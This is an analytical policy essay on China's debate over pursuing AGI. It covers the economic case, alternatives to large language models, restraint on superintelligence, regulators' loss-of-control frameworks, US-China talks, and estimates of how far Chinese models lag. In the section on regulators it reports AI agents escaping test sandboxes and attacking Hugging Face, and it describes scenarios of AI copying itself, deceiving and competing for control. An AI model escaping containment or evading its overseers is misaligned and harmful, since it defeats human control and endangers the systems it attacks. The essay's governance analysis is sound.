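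An invented example shows how much each claim matters. Suppose a programme costs 1 trillion yuan, there is a 20% chance of AGI arriving while it runs, and the programme raises China's chance of getting there first by 10 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance that the programme is the reason China gets there first. Suppose also that AGI would add 10% a year to an economy of about 140 trillion yuan, or 14 trillion, and that the country in second place would get the same gain later. If second place means a delay of six months, being late costs 7 trillion yuan, and 2% of that is 140 billion, far less than the programme costs. If it means ten years, being late costs 140 trillion, and 2% of that is 2.8 trillion, more than the programme costs. The programme breaks even at a delay of a little over three and a half years.

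Doubling the chance that AGI arrives in time halves that figure. But estimates of how long a lead would last range from weeks to forever, so the result depends most on the second premise. The third premise also matters, because if Chinese companies would reach AGI just as fast without the programme, the 10 points fall to zero and no advantage is large enough to justify the programme. The example leaves out war and coercion, where people like Zhu would expect the largest losses.

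**Is AGI near?** Lu Chuanying objects that industry sets the definitions and that its forecasts are too optimistic. This is a good objection because the advocates don't agree on what AGI means. Wu defines it as a system with 80% of human abilities. The Huanqiu article defines it as one that learns efficiently and can set and complete its own tasks in complex, changing environments. A country could reach one of these long before the other. Some Chinese engineers also told the Wall Street Journal that the technology was too immature for its worst dangers to seem close.

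The reply is that experts have also underestimated AI progress. Zhu noted in 2023 that only six months earlier, many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable. China's internet regulator wrote in 2025 that AI might make sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare, but not necessarily to start a large programme now. New chip factories will come too late if AGI is two years away, and most of the hardware the state buys today will be scrap by the time AGI arrives if it is thirty years away. The case for a state-led programme is strongest if AGI is perhaps five to fifteen years away, but nobody has shown that it is.

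Gao asserts that the lead would last but doesn't explain how. The best objection comes from Yu Xiaohui, the head of a state institute, who wrote in the Party's own journal that Chinese firms catch up within one or two cycles. He probably exaggerates. If a cycle takes a few weeks, his claim implies that Chinese firms are at most two or three months behind, and many of their own researchers think the gap is larger. His claim is more believable for single techniques than for whole models. But even a gap of six months or a year is much shorter than the three and a half years in the example.

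Zhu's comparison with the atomic bomb supports having the technology eventually, but it doesn't help the case for being first either. The United States first tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949 and China in 1964. China got the bomb 19 years after the United States and still gained the protection it wanted, and Chinese people remember the programme as a triumph.

Supporters can reply that earlier followers caught up because leaders sold access to their products and published much of their research. A leader that kept an AGI system to itself, or used it to build better ones, might be much harder to follow. They can also argue that the United States already uses its lead in chips to hold China back, so it might do the same with AGI. This is a serious reply, and most of the state-led case depends on it. But it is a prediction, while Yu's evidence, even if it is generous to Chinese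 firms, comes from existing models.

In early 2025, the premise that markets would underfund AGI looked like the safest of the three. Alibaba and Tencent had put $341 million into Zhipu, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was valued above $3.3 billion. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI "delusional".

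By February 2025, however, Zhu Xiaohu was saying that DeepSeek almost made him believe in AGI. DeepSeek's latest funding round valued the company at more than 20 times that $3.3 billion ceiling, and Zhipu sold shares on the stock market. Supporters can reply that the money came only after DeepSeek had proved itself, and that some of it came from state-owned companies.

Supporters also have a better argument from economics. A company funds research only to the extent that it expects to profit, but much of the benefit of an open-weight model goes to users who never pay for it, such as a machine shop in Liaoning that runs a free copy. Companies will therefore do less of this research than would be best for the country. That justifies public money for frontier research, which the government can provide through compute vouchers, purchases and grants without making AGI a national goal.

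Zhang pointed out in 2024 that companies won't pool their chips with rivals on their own. Pooling would probably need an order from the state. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would have to give up machines they use to serve customers, and an official would have to decide which laboratory received them and for what purpose. Gao would use them to train large models, while Zhu Songchun, whose institute is looking for a different route to general intelligence, presumably would not.

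## The case for reaching general intelligence without relying on large language models

In 2023 Zhu Songchun asked the state to treat AGI as it had once treated the atomic bomb, but he did not want it to fund ever larger language models. He likens China's achievements in building those models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Other senior Chinese scientists share some of his doubts, though few go as far. They think China should aim for general intelligence without assuming that American laboratories have found the only way to reach it.

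### Small data, big tasks

Developers train a large language model on trillions of tokens for one simple task, predicting the next token. Zhu calls this "big data, small task" and wants the reverse, a system that learns from little data and can do many tasks. For example, a child who has handled a few cups can fill one, pass it to a guest and guess that it will break on a stone floor.

In an interview published by a state-run financial news site, Zhu set three conditions for general AI (Yuan, 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). The system must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions driven by values rather than data. A robot that washes the dishes on command fails the last two conditions, while one that sees water on the kitchen floor and mops it up because it values people's safety would meet them.

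Zhu's institute tests for this with the Tong Test, which he modelled on developmental tests for infants. It covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as the system's values, from basic self-interest to the interests of a group.

The emphasis on values should appeal to officials, according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers now train a language model and then correct its bad answers, which doesn't guarantee good answers to new questions. A system with the right values built in might stay within the Party's limits with less correction. But Zhu still has to show that he can specify such values and check that a system has kept them. A machine that chooses its own tasks can also go wrong in more ways than one that only follows instructions.

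### The argument about the narrative

Zhu also argues that the United States benefits from a story that general AI requires more data, computing power and chips than other countries can get. Investors who believe this story send their money to American companies, while firms elsewhere lose confidence and invest timidly, so the gap widens. He thinks China wasted resources in 2023, when its companies rushed out similar models in the "Battle of the Hundred Models". CSET translates his advice as "you do you, and I'll do me", although the Chinese verb means "fight".

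DeepSeek's R1 came out about a week after the interview and supported Zhu's claim that people had exaggerated the chip barrier. But R1 is a large language model, the kind of system Zhu considers a dead end.

### A simulated child

Zhu taught and worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before he moved to China in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated girl whom he calls the first AGI agent. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* includes his remarks to the state broadcaster CGTN about her development.

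Tong Tong started in one small room with toys on a table, where she learned to pick things up and stack them. Her programmers then gave her a larger room to walk and dance in, and later a three-bedroom flat with a washing machine, parents, grandparents and a little brother. After attending a kindergarten, she moved to a simulated town, where one of her tasks was to go back and forth among the residents to find out who was responsible for a cat.

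The stages follow from Zhu's theory, since each adds a few new things to learn from. But a simulated flat contains only what its programmers put there, and they may leave out details of a real kitchen, such as torn packaging or a drawer that sticks. Zhu gave CGTN no score for comparing Tong Tong with a child or a chatbot.

In the same remarks he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise money. His institute has commercial interests too. In August 2025 it opened a Shanghai incubator with a local venture capital firm, and Caixin's commentary *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) presents the incubator as the start of a "post-language-model era". Companies in the incubator work on protein discovery, 3D modelling and railway inspection. Another, Infiniflow, depends on language models, because its product RAGFlow searches a firm's documents for passages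 that a language model can use in its answers.

### What other senior scientists think

Hannas and his co-authors collected public criticisms of language models from leading Chinese scientists.

| Scientist | Position | Complaint about language models | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Founder of Zhipu | Making them bigger still works but won't be enough | Connect them to the physical world and learn from the brain |
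| Zhang Yaqin | Tsinghua University; former president of Baidu | They use computing power inefficiently and don't understand the physical world | Combine them with physical laws and structured knowledge |
| Huang Tiejun | Founder of the Beijing Academy of AI | They learn from static data | Combine them with robots and brain-inspired AI |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | They don't work as brains do | Copy the brain's structure and the way it evolved |
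| Zhu Songchun | Beijing Institute for General AI | They lack a cognitive architecture and causal reasoning | Build systems around cognition and values |

Tang, Zhang and Huang would build on language models, while Zeng and Zhu would start from something else. The first view is also common among critics in other countries.

To check the public statements against research, the CSET team searched for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 78 and discarded 15 as off topic. One specialist then chose 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on problems that stop language models from achieving general intelligence.

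This search was designed to find critics, so it can't show how many Chinese researchers think language models will be enough. Researchers can also study a weakness in language models without being sceptics. One of the 24 papers that are supposed to cast doubt on the technology is a 2021 study of how to control what a language model writes. Its authors include Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who have both built companies on language models. Yang founded his, Moonshot, after the paper came out.

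The study is better evidence that such doubts are respectable in China and have reached officials. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a former vice-minister of science, said China must explore general AI in multiple ways.

### Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a second CSET study, presents the inland city as a test of one alternative to large language models. The organisers of the test want to put AI into factories, laboratories and public services and let it learn from what happens there. The services should then improve and give the AI better experience to learn from.

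In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local high-tech zone announced a general AI platform for industry and science. In November 2022 Peking University helped set up an institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society in which software agents stand in for people. A city official could close a bridge in the simulator to see how traffic and public opinion might change before closing the real one.

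Zhu presented the first version in October 2024 and said it could help cities monitor population movements and warn of problems early. Its developers say it can simulate millions of people. The CSET authors worry that the state will use it for social control, while Zhu plays down any link with China's urban surveillance systems.

Much of the Wuhan programme looks like AI Plus. The city's AI computing centre had 270 users in March 2023 and served 300 companies by September 2024. Its capacity was 0.4 EFLOPS, a tiny fraction of the national target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. A trade association counted 995 AI firms in the city in 2023, and a local newspaper reported "more than 1,000" in October 2024. The centre's main model, Zidong Taichu, is a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, so half of this alternative route still relies on large models.

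The argument that Wuhan's projects will lead to AGI relies mostly on what their organisers call them and say they hope to achieve. Hannas and colleagues report no experiment in which AI became more generally capable by working in the city. A fair test would compare two similar models, only one of which had learned from Wuhan's factories, on tasks new to both.

### The main lines of research

**Embodied AI** learns by acting through a body, which can be a robot, a car or a simulated figure like Tong Tong. Supporters argue that the physical world corrects mistakes in a way text can't, because a robot that misjudges the weight of a cup will drop it. Robots could also share what they learn. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese guide from October 2024 that grades embodied systems in stages, the last of which is AGI. Beijing's city government plans to have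 about 10,000 such robots working by 2027.

**Brain-inspired AI** copies features of the nervous system. In the spiking networks that Zeng Yi studies, an artificial neuron sends a pulse only when its accumulated inputs pass a threshold, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Neurons that stay silent use little energy on suitable chips. Other researchers are looking for learning rules closer to those of biological brains, partly so that a network can learn a new skill without losing an old one.

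**Swarm intelligence** is the ability of many agents, each with limited knowledge, to do together what none could do alone. Drones that divide up a search area are a simple example. Zhu hopes group intelligence will emerge from the agents in the Wuhan social simulator.

**Brain–computer interfaces** read signals from the nervous system and turn them into commands that can, for example, let a paralysed patient move a cursor. Chinese researchers also want to use them to enhance healthy people and combine human and machine intelligence. The National Natural Science Foundation has funding categories for work that merges AI with neuroscience, according to CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*. Brain–computer interfaces are the least direct route to AGI, because enhancing a person does not create an artificial intelligence. They would help mainly if engineers could use the recordings to understand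 how brains learn.

The Five-Year Plan supports all four lines of research. Its sentence on exploring AGI also encourages embodied AI and swarm intelligence, according to Qian's translation in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The plan lists brain-computer interfaces among its future industries and puts brain-inspired intelligence under brain science. The Chinese Academy of Sciences published its own plan in 2026, with AI and brain-computer interfaces among its priorities, according to Kumari's *Beyond AI*. These are lists of priorities rather than budgets. China aims to raise research spending by at least 7% a year, but the Five-Year Plan doesn't say how much each line will get.

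### What the institutes and robot makers have shown

Most of the evidence so far comes from robots. China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90% of the world's total, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that researches China. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Videos of humanoids dancing or kickboxing usually show programmed routines or remote control.

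Humanoid robots are also expensive. A Chinese brokerage calculates that a buyer who wants the money back in two years can pay up to 160,000 yuan for a robot that replaces a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. The average price is 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the robot does only half as much as the worker, the break-even price falls to 80,000 yuan, unless the robot works longer hours.

In February 2026 a Beijing robotics centre released Tien Kung 3.0, a humanoid that can keep its balance on rough ground and cross obstacles in a simulated factory, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026). These abilities show progress in movement but are little evidence of judgement. In *Big Tech Can Scale, Others Should Focus on Vertical Applications*, Sun Maosong of Tsinghua University says he thinks it almost impossible that humanoids will work by themselves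 in open, everyday settings within the next few years.

The Beijing Academy of AI, which Huang founded, launched four agents at its conference in June 2026. One reads heart scans, and the academy's director says it diagnoses as accurately as the top specialists at the hospital that helped build it, according to a China Securities Journal report. Another helps scientists plan experiments and write papers. A third, which the academy advertises as cutting token costs by 30%, lets visitors chat with digital doubles of the academy's experts. These agents may be useful, but they are closer to AI Plus than to a new kind of general intelligence.

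So far, none of these institutes has shown a system that uses a different method and matches the best language models across a wide range of tasks. Such a system would be the strongest evidence for Zhu's position.

### How well the criticisms have aged

The critics were most wrong about reasoning. In January 2025, CSET researchers wrote that language models lacked a "reasoning engine" and might be good enough for cover letters, travel plans and school essays. Since then the models have improved greatly in mathematics and programming, and companies sell agents that use them for long tasks. Tang's own company claims to have matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Critics can still say that the models reason differently from people, but planners can no longer infer much from that about what the models will be unable to do.

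Their complaint about the physical world has held up better, as the humanoids show. Yet many robot makers are now tackling the problem with "vision-language-action" models, which use a language model to interpret camera images and then produce movements. Pu Muming, a neuroscientist who leads a major research consortium, expects humanoids to be the most active field of the next five to ten years and says a language model can serve as a robot's brain. If he is right, embodied AI extends the American method.

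Part of the dispute is about how to define AGI. A system without a body could qualify under the usual definition, but Zhu's definition also requires values and the ability to find its own tasks, so better exam results alone would not persuade him that a system is AGI.

The contrast between China's varied approaches to AI and the West's focus on one has also weakened. David Silver raised $1.1 billion for a company that relies on learning by trial and error rather than on human data. Yann LeCun founded a laboratory in Paris to pursue his own approach, and Fei-Fei Li's company in San Francisco builds models that generate 3D worlds. All three are using private money to test alternatives to text-trained models.

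### Would other methods need fewer chips?

Supporters argue that because China is short of advanced chips, it has more reason than the United States to look for methods that need fewer of them. The manager of Zhu's Shanghai incubator points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips drawing 150 megawatts uses as much power as 7.5 million brains.

The comparison is a little unfair, because one trained model can serve millions of people at once, but it still shows that general intelligence doesn't have to use enormous amounts of power. It doesn't give engineers a method, though, and evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain before any child began to learn.

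Embodied AI may not save much computing power either. Zhu Jun, who founded the Beijing company Shengshu and does not support the small-data approach, says that "world models", which predict what will happen in a robot's surroundings, need large-scale data and remain expensive to train (China Securities Journal). MERICS found that most leading Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products. Unitree and Galbot train robots or produce data with Nvidia's simulation software, and several firms use its chips inside their robots. American controls have not focused on these chips, but could do so as the chips become more powerful.

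Methods that need fewer chips would also be hard to keep within one country. If Chinese scientists published a way to train a capable system with a tenth of the chips, American companies could use the same method with ten times as many chips. China would still gain, since it could build systems that it doesn't have enough chips to build now, but it might not catch up.

The better argument for these research lines is that they give a country an alternative if progress on language models stops. Nobody knows how much more progress bigger models will bring, and the argument doesn't depend on language models being a dead end. Sun thinks the limits of scaling are very uncertain, but still wants a small number of top Chinese teams to keep following the frontier.

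Hannas and colleagues go further and compare the opportunity with solar panels, where early state backing helped China reach at least 75% of world production. But solar cells already worked when China began to support the industry, and its companies made them better and cheaper. Nobody has yet built the kind of general intelligence Zhu wants, which for now is a reason to give his institute research grants rather than production targets.

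## The case for restraint on AGI and superintelligence

Zeng Yi, who thinks AI should copy the structure of the brain, also thinks scientists should hold back from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people in nearly all fields. At the time of his January 2026 interview with People's Daily, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), he worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and headed a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. China Daily published English excerpts in February in *Superintelligence development* (2026). The editors introduced them by citing an open letter, backed by several AI pioneers, that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence.

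### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng does not object to AGI, which he describes as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence and has many uses. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people might not understand.

His main worry is that a small error in such a system's goals could become a catastrophe because the system would be so capable. For example, a household assistant that gives slightly too much weight to saving electricity turns the lights off early. A system with the same fault that ran the national grid and could outwit its operators might cut off power to hospitals.

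Developers now correct models by asking people to rate their answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters prefer. Zeng also expects this method to fail with superintelligence. The usual explanation is that raters cannot judge work they do not understand. Zeng would like a superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, but he does not explain how to make this happen. People would also struggle to tell an altruistic system from one that was pretending.

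Zeng thinks a single country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making it safe for everyone would take international cooperation and an effective institution to coordinate it. He assigns more responsibility to the leading countries. In the English excerpts, he doesn't repeat the letter's call for a ban, and concludes that it is better "to slow down a bit". But he says that safety must come first and that developers should not lower guardrails to make models more capable. Meeting those conditions would mean not building superintelligence until it was safe.

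In July 2026, by then a professor at Renmin University, he was blunter, telling the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

The weak point in Zeng's position is the line between AGI and superintelligence. An AGI as good as the best AI researchers could work on its own successor, and thousands of copies could do so at once. If that work went quickly, a country that aimed only for AGI might get superintelligence soon afterwards, and his argument would then apply to AGI too. If the work took decades, China could pursue AGI and still stop before superintelligence. The question already matters in practice because several Chinese developers plan models that help train themselves.

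### What regulators have written about loss of control

The CAC, China's internet regulator, oversees an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces how the framework's wording has changed, and Mint summarises the latest version.

| Date | Document | Wording on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
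| September 2025 | Second framework | The same scenario, now after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; adds a principle of preventing loss of control |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents, from the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT | Lists "operational loss of control" as a risk |
| September 2026 | Third framework | AI increasingly does tasks for people, acts in the physical world and deceives |

An expert commentary on the CAC's website connected the 2025 principle with dangers to human survival and development. In 2024 and 2025 the regulator wrote about AI systems that did not exist, while the agent policy and the latest framework deal with systems already in use.

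Two incidents had made the danger less abstract. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In August, researchers reported that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

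The agent policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first.

None of this requires developers to stop making models more capable. China has held products back before, though. In 2023, for example, companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But a rule about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during testing and one of the models was still unreleased.

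In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a December article in People's Daily, Zhang Hongshi (2026) proposes safety requirements for AI systems at every stage, from development and testing to retirement. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wants regulators to monitor high-risk systems closely, keep records that auditors can check, and have people ready to take over.

That plan fits badly with open-weight models. A company can retire a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and any of them can remove its safeguards. Supporters of open release answer that defenders benefit too. After the July attack, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. Open models can be useful for investigating an attack, but that doesn't help much if the escaped system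 is itself an open model.

### Xi's speech and the Party's journals

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to ensure this. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Party journal Qiushi, equated stability without speed with stagnation, and speed without stability with recklessness.

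Taken literally, Xi's words would rule out building any system that people could not control, which is close to Zeng's view. But Xi gave no test for control and named no capability that developers should avoid. Officials have so far treated his words as a reason to build more oversight while development continues.

Party writers disagree about how unusual the dangers of AI are. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* that AI is an extension of human labour and intellect with no consciousness or values of its own. He warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. In a July essay in Qiushi itself, translated by Sinocism, the pseudonymous Wen Ping also insisted that AI is a tool, but worried more about people surrendering their judgement to algorithms that decide who gets information, resources and opportunities.

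The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in Yang's argument. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), Zhong Yan's (2026) commentary for Qiushi's website, compares the agents to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers. The agents had no malice, but they had a goal and enough tools, and they found a route their designers had not foreseen. Zhong's most useful point is that an agent can reach a harmful result through hundreds or thousands of small operations, so checking that each thing it says is safe does not make the whole task safe.

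So a machine can be a mere tool, as Yang insists, and still escape its user's control. Zeng's case is also stronger without his claim that superintelligence would be conscious, since nothing Zhong describes depends on consciousness. Still, Zhong wrote that the answer was to speed up AI governance, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use AI.

Qiushi used its strongest language in mid-November. The journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The term usually means that AI systems improve one another so fast that they surpass people. The Chinese phrase, 智能爆发, is looser, and some Chinese readers take it as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only rapid progress.

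Matt Sheehan says the Qiushi piece contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. In 2025, the CAC had already described much of the same scenario, including a sudden leap in intelligence and a contest for control. But the Qiushi piece reached a new audience, because Party officials who never read technical frameworks do read the journal. Some readers take the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and jacquesthibs notes that it does not call for slowing down.

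### Why Beijing rejected the American calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on American developers to moderate the pace of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. China responded within two days. According to CNA, China Daily's editorial writers called the plan a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, spoke of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

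Most of this attacks the Americans' motives, but people with selfish motives can still be right about a danger. If American companies slowed down by themselves, Chinese companies would catch up, so Beijing might have been expected to welcome the idea, and the editorials don't explain why it didn't.

Its hostility makes more sense given the rest of Amodei's proposal. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips and take other steps to slow China. China would then face a slowdown imposed under rules it had not helped write. Xi had made the same complaint in July, when he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others.

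China also makes an argument about fairness. Xi presented AI as something poorer countries need more of, and China has promised them 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. A general slowdown would leave those countries further from the technology. This is a better argument against slowing the spread of existing AI than against delaying superintelligence, since poorer countries are not waiting for superintelligence.

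In his 13 September article on threats from AI, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, also called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and named American models such as Mythos among the dangers. Halter (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* that the Party worries most about losing control of the political process. If so, a phrase like "safe and controllable" may refer to the Party's control over citizens as much as to human control over machines. A regulator could then meet the Party's aim by censoring chatbots, without doing anything to keep machines under human control.

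Chinese developers may also see less reason for alarm. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She also said Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. People who rarely look for dangers will find fewer of them, which weakens her first explanation.

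### When the risk counts against an AGI goal

An official can believe everything Zeng says about superintelligence and still want a Chinese AGI programme. She may think the Americans will build superintelligence anyway, so China would face the danger whether or not it took part. If it stayed out, it would know less about how such systems fail and have less influence over the rules. She might also prefer one state programme to several rival companies, because the government could order a single programme to stop.

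Her decision should depend on how much China's programme changes the risk of catastrophe, not on how large the risk is. A 20% chance of catastrophe would be no reason to stay out if nothing China did could alter it, but a 1% chance would be a very good reason if half of it came from China's own programme.

Even a small increase in the risk of losing control of AI could outweigh the economic case. In the hypothetical trillion-yuan programme, if coming second meant a ten-year delay, the expected gain was 2.8 trillion yuan, or 1.8 trillion after costs. Suppose losing control of AI would cost China only twenty years of output, about 2,800 trillion yuan. The 1.8 trillion disappears if the programme raises that risk by about one in 1,500. If Chinese safety research lowered the risk by the same amount, the net gain would double. Nobody can estimate the programme's effect on the risk that precisely,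 or even be sure whether it would raise or lower it.

A deadline is one thing that would make a programme more likely to add to the danger. Testing takes time, and an official whose promotion depends on reaching AGI by 2030 has a reason to cut it short. This is an argument against a state target with a date, and it applies less to company research without a deadline.

Another risk is a closer race. Zeng warns against an "arms race", in which a Chinese crash programme might lead American developers to drop precautions, and an American one might do the same to Chinese developers. As long as Chinese companies mostly reproduce what American ones have already built, they probably add less to this pressure, and officials have a reasonable excuse for not slowing down. That excuse gets weaker as the gap closes. Companies that are behind can also cause accidents, as Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox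 suggests.

Restraint is most attractive when the other side would hold back too. If both countries stopped short of superintelligence, neither would fall behind, so China's wish to catch up would no longer be a reason to refuse. Each would need a way to check on the other, though. Inspectors could count chips and data centres, but would find it harder to tell whether a cluster was training a weather model or a system that improves itself.

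### Talks between China and the United States

Scholars began discussing AI risks before their governments did. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, according to Tsinghua's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Scientists hold a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose founders include the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin and their Western colleagues Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

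At the fifth of these meetings, in London in April 2026, participants warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill might gain some of the cyberattack abilities that states have. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) reports that they asked governments to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Governments should find this easier to agree on than a limit on superintelligence, because neither side has to give up anything it wants to keep such tools from criminals.

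Official talks resumed when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to a government dialogue on AI. After their September meeting, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

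The two leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. It is therefore unclear whether the guardrails would limit which systems developers may build or only how armies and criminals may use them.

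## Whether Chinese developers can keep up with American ones

How far behind Chinese companies are partly determines how much they add to a dangerous race and how much they could gain from one. Estimates varied widely in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported the next day. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the reports' use of different tests.

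### Turning scores into months

A lag in months is how long after an American model first reached some level a Chinese model reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

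The size of the gap depends on what "clearly" means. Because the scores are estimates, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with a rival if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous rule. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

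Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By the strict rule, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so it was at least five months behind at release. By the generous rule, the two might count as level because their 1.9-point difference is small next to the margin of error, and the lag would be shorter.

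Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8. It calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. This is closer to the strict result than to the usually quoted four months.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. In early 2026 the distinction made little difference, because the strongest open models were Chinese and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below K2.6. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

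The gap in model capabilities can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Among models that do not reason step by step before answering, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points, compared with 8 points at the current pace.

New models appear every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores, so anyone measuring a Chinese model's lag has to decide how to compare it with American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three choices: the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, the one that scores just below it, or a smooth line through all the scores. The first makes the lag look too short and the second too long, so scaling01 prefers the line.

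*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the first method in June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The 3.4-month figure also measures the gap at GLM-5.2's release, when a follower's lag tends to look smallest, while Epoch's average includes the weeks when American companies had released new models and Chinese companies had not.

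### Tests of hacking skill

Governments have tested Chinese models most thoroughly on cyberattacks, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts these models four to seven months behind the frontier, based on two kinds of test that the institute ran.

The first kind was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They ranged from beginner level to work for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind.

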